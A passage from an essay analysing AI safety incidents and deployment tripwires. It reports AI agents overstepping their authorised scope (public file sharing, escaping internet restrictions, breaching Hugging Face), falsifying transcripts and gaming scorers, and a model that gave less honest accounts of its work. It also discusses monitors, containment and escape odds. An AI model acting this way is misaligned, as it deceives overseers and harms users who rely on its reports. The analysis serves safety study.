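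Impossible tasks should be part of such a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Testers could count how often agents report that a task can't be done and stop, as a good agent would. But impossible security tasks may not be the only trigger. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* mentions agents that shared files through a public website even though their task allowed only local files. OpenAI cautions that these individual cases don't indicate how often misalignment occurs.

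The agents also tampered with the transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained false records of what an agent had done. All the cases METR found, however, were small tests meant to help fool the scorer. A tripwire that relies on transcripts needs a second record that the agents can't access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two kinds of alignment test. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

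Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a propensity result stopping a deployment. OpenAI had measured the behaviour beforehand and could compare it with an earlier model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) relays OpenAI's results from a test modelled on the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol probed neighbouring servers in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

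There is no public evidence that OpenAI had fixed a threshold in advance. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain gave no number for the bar and did not say when it was set. The company may have had an internal figure, but on the public record its staff looked at propensity results and made a judgement rather than following a tripwire.

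A limit on the rise over GPT-6 Astra would probably have tripped, because OpenAI described the results as a regression. This is also a judgement, because OpenAI hasn't said how large the regression was.

The ladder's main response to action beyond the authorised scope is to restrict the model's autonomy, so a developer following it might have released the model but required users to approve its actions. OpenAI's decision was stricter and probably better, because users who approve actions rely on the model's account of what it is doing, and this model's accounts had become less honest. The response should therefore move up a rung when deception and unauthorised action rise together.

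A tripwire would have led to much the same result for users, but that result would have depended less on circumstances. Days before cancelling the release, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models because an agent had evaded its internet restrictions. Without that incident, it might have decided differently. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, and the case is little evidence of what it would do with an unsafe model that customers loved.

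Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This supports the worry that training an agent to persist at assigned work also makes it overstep. But the previous release had become both more capable and better at staying in scope, so greater capability doesn't always bring more overstepping.

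### Alignment failures or security failures

People who study AI alignment mostly see these events as evidence about what the models are inclined to do. If so, developers need to measure those inclinations and find out where they come from. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach calls it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, a check that could take weeks or months.

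Many security specialists think the company neglected basic precautions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor partly agree in an essay for AI as Normal Technology. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably achieve more than one spent on alignment. However, they don't consider control solved, because agents' abilities keep improving. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing.

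There is a strong case that the breach itself was a security failure. If the agents had had no route to the internet, they couldn't have attacked Hugging Face, whatever their scores. A developer doesn't need to measure an agent's goals before isolating a cybersecurity test properly, so strict containment should be permanent for these tests.

Agents' propensity to attempt escape still matters when they are contained. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of escape attempts, and a company runs 20,000 agents. If one agent in 1,000 makes an attempt, the company should expect 0.2 escapes. If one in ten does, it should expect 20. The second figure is an underestimate, because persistent agents try repeatedly and can tell each other what worked.

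The security interpretation also fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly. Customers would have given the model access to their own files and accounts, and it would have been useless without that access. Containment can limit the damage a dishonest agent does, but the user still needs an honest report of its work.

The two sides disagree most about the future. AI as Normal Technology describes it as somewhat reassuring that the agents' misbehaviour became obvious while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. If that continues, developers will have time to improve their controls after each incident. But *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If later models' reasoning is even harder to monitor, both containment and propensity tests will have to rely on fewer warnings.

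### The cases and the changes they suggest

| | Long-running model | Hugging Face breach | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could OpenAI have measured? | Attempts to leave the sandbox during long runs | Probing and unauthorised communication during training | Deception and action beyond scope, both of which it did measure |
| Would this have crossed a reasonable threshold? (judgement) | Probably, if the runs were long enough | Almost certainly, if one escape was enough to trip | Probably, under a limit on the rise over GPT-6 Astra |
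| What response would have followed? (judgement) | Shorter tasks and human approval | Loss of outside access within hours, then a halt | Restricted autonomy, or no release |
| Would it have helped? (judgement) | A little; a stricter restart might have mattered more | Probably in late May; less surely in late June | Little change for users, but a more predictable decision |
| What should change in the design? | Test for as long as customers run the agent; count blocked attempts; count escapes in capability evaluations | Trip on one confirmed escape; stop by default; test groups and impossible tasks; keep records that agents can't alter | Publish the threshold before testing; respond more strictly when deception rises too |
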